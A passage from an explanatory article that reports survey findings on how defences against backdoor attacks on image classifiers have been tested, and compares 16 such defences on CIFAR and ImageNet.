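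The other tests were often narrow. More than 73% of the defences were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet collection. BadNets and Blend were the most common attacks, and the newest of the five most common attacks dates from 2021. Only nine of the 183 papers reported any measure of how well the attack was hidden. NoiSec's backdoor tests, which used three established attacks on CIFAR-10, are fairly typical.

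Abad, Krček and colleagues also tested 16 defences on three image collections and four types of network. PDB, the defence that plants its own trigger, was among the best on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-100. Spectral signatures often preserved accuracy on clean images but didn't stop the attacks. On ImageNet, only Metasift, which checks the data before training, kept the attack success rate near zero while keeping accuracy on clean images at roughly 66% to 80%. The other defences either let the attacks through or ruined the classifier.
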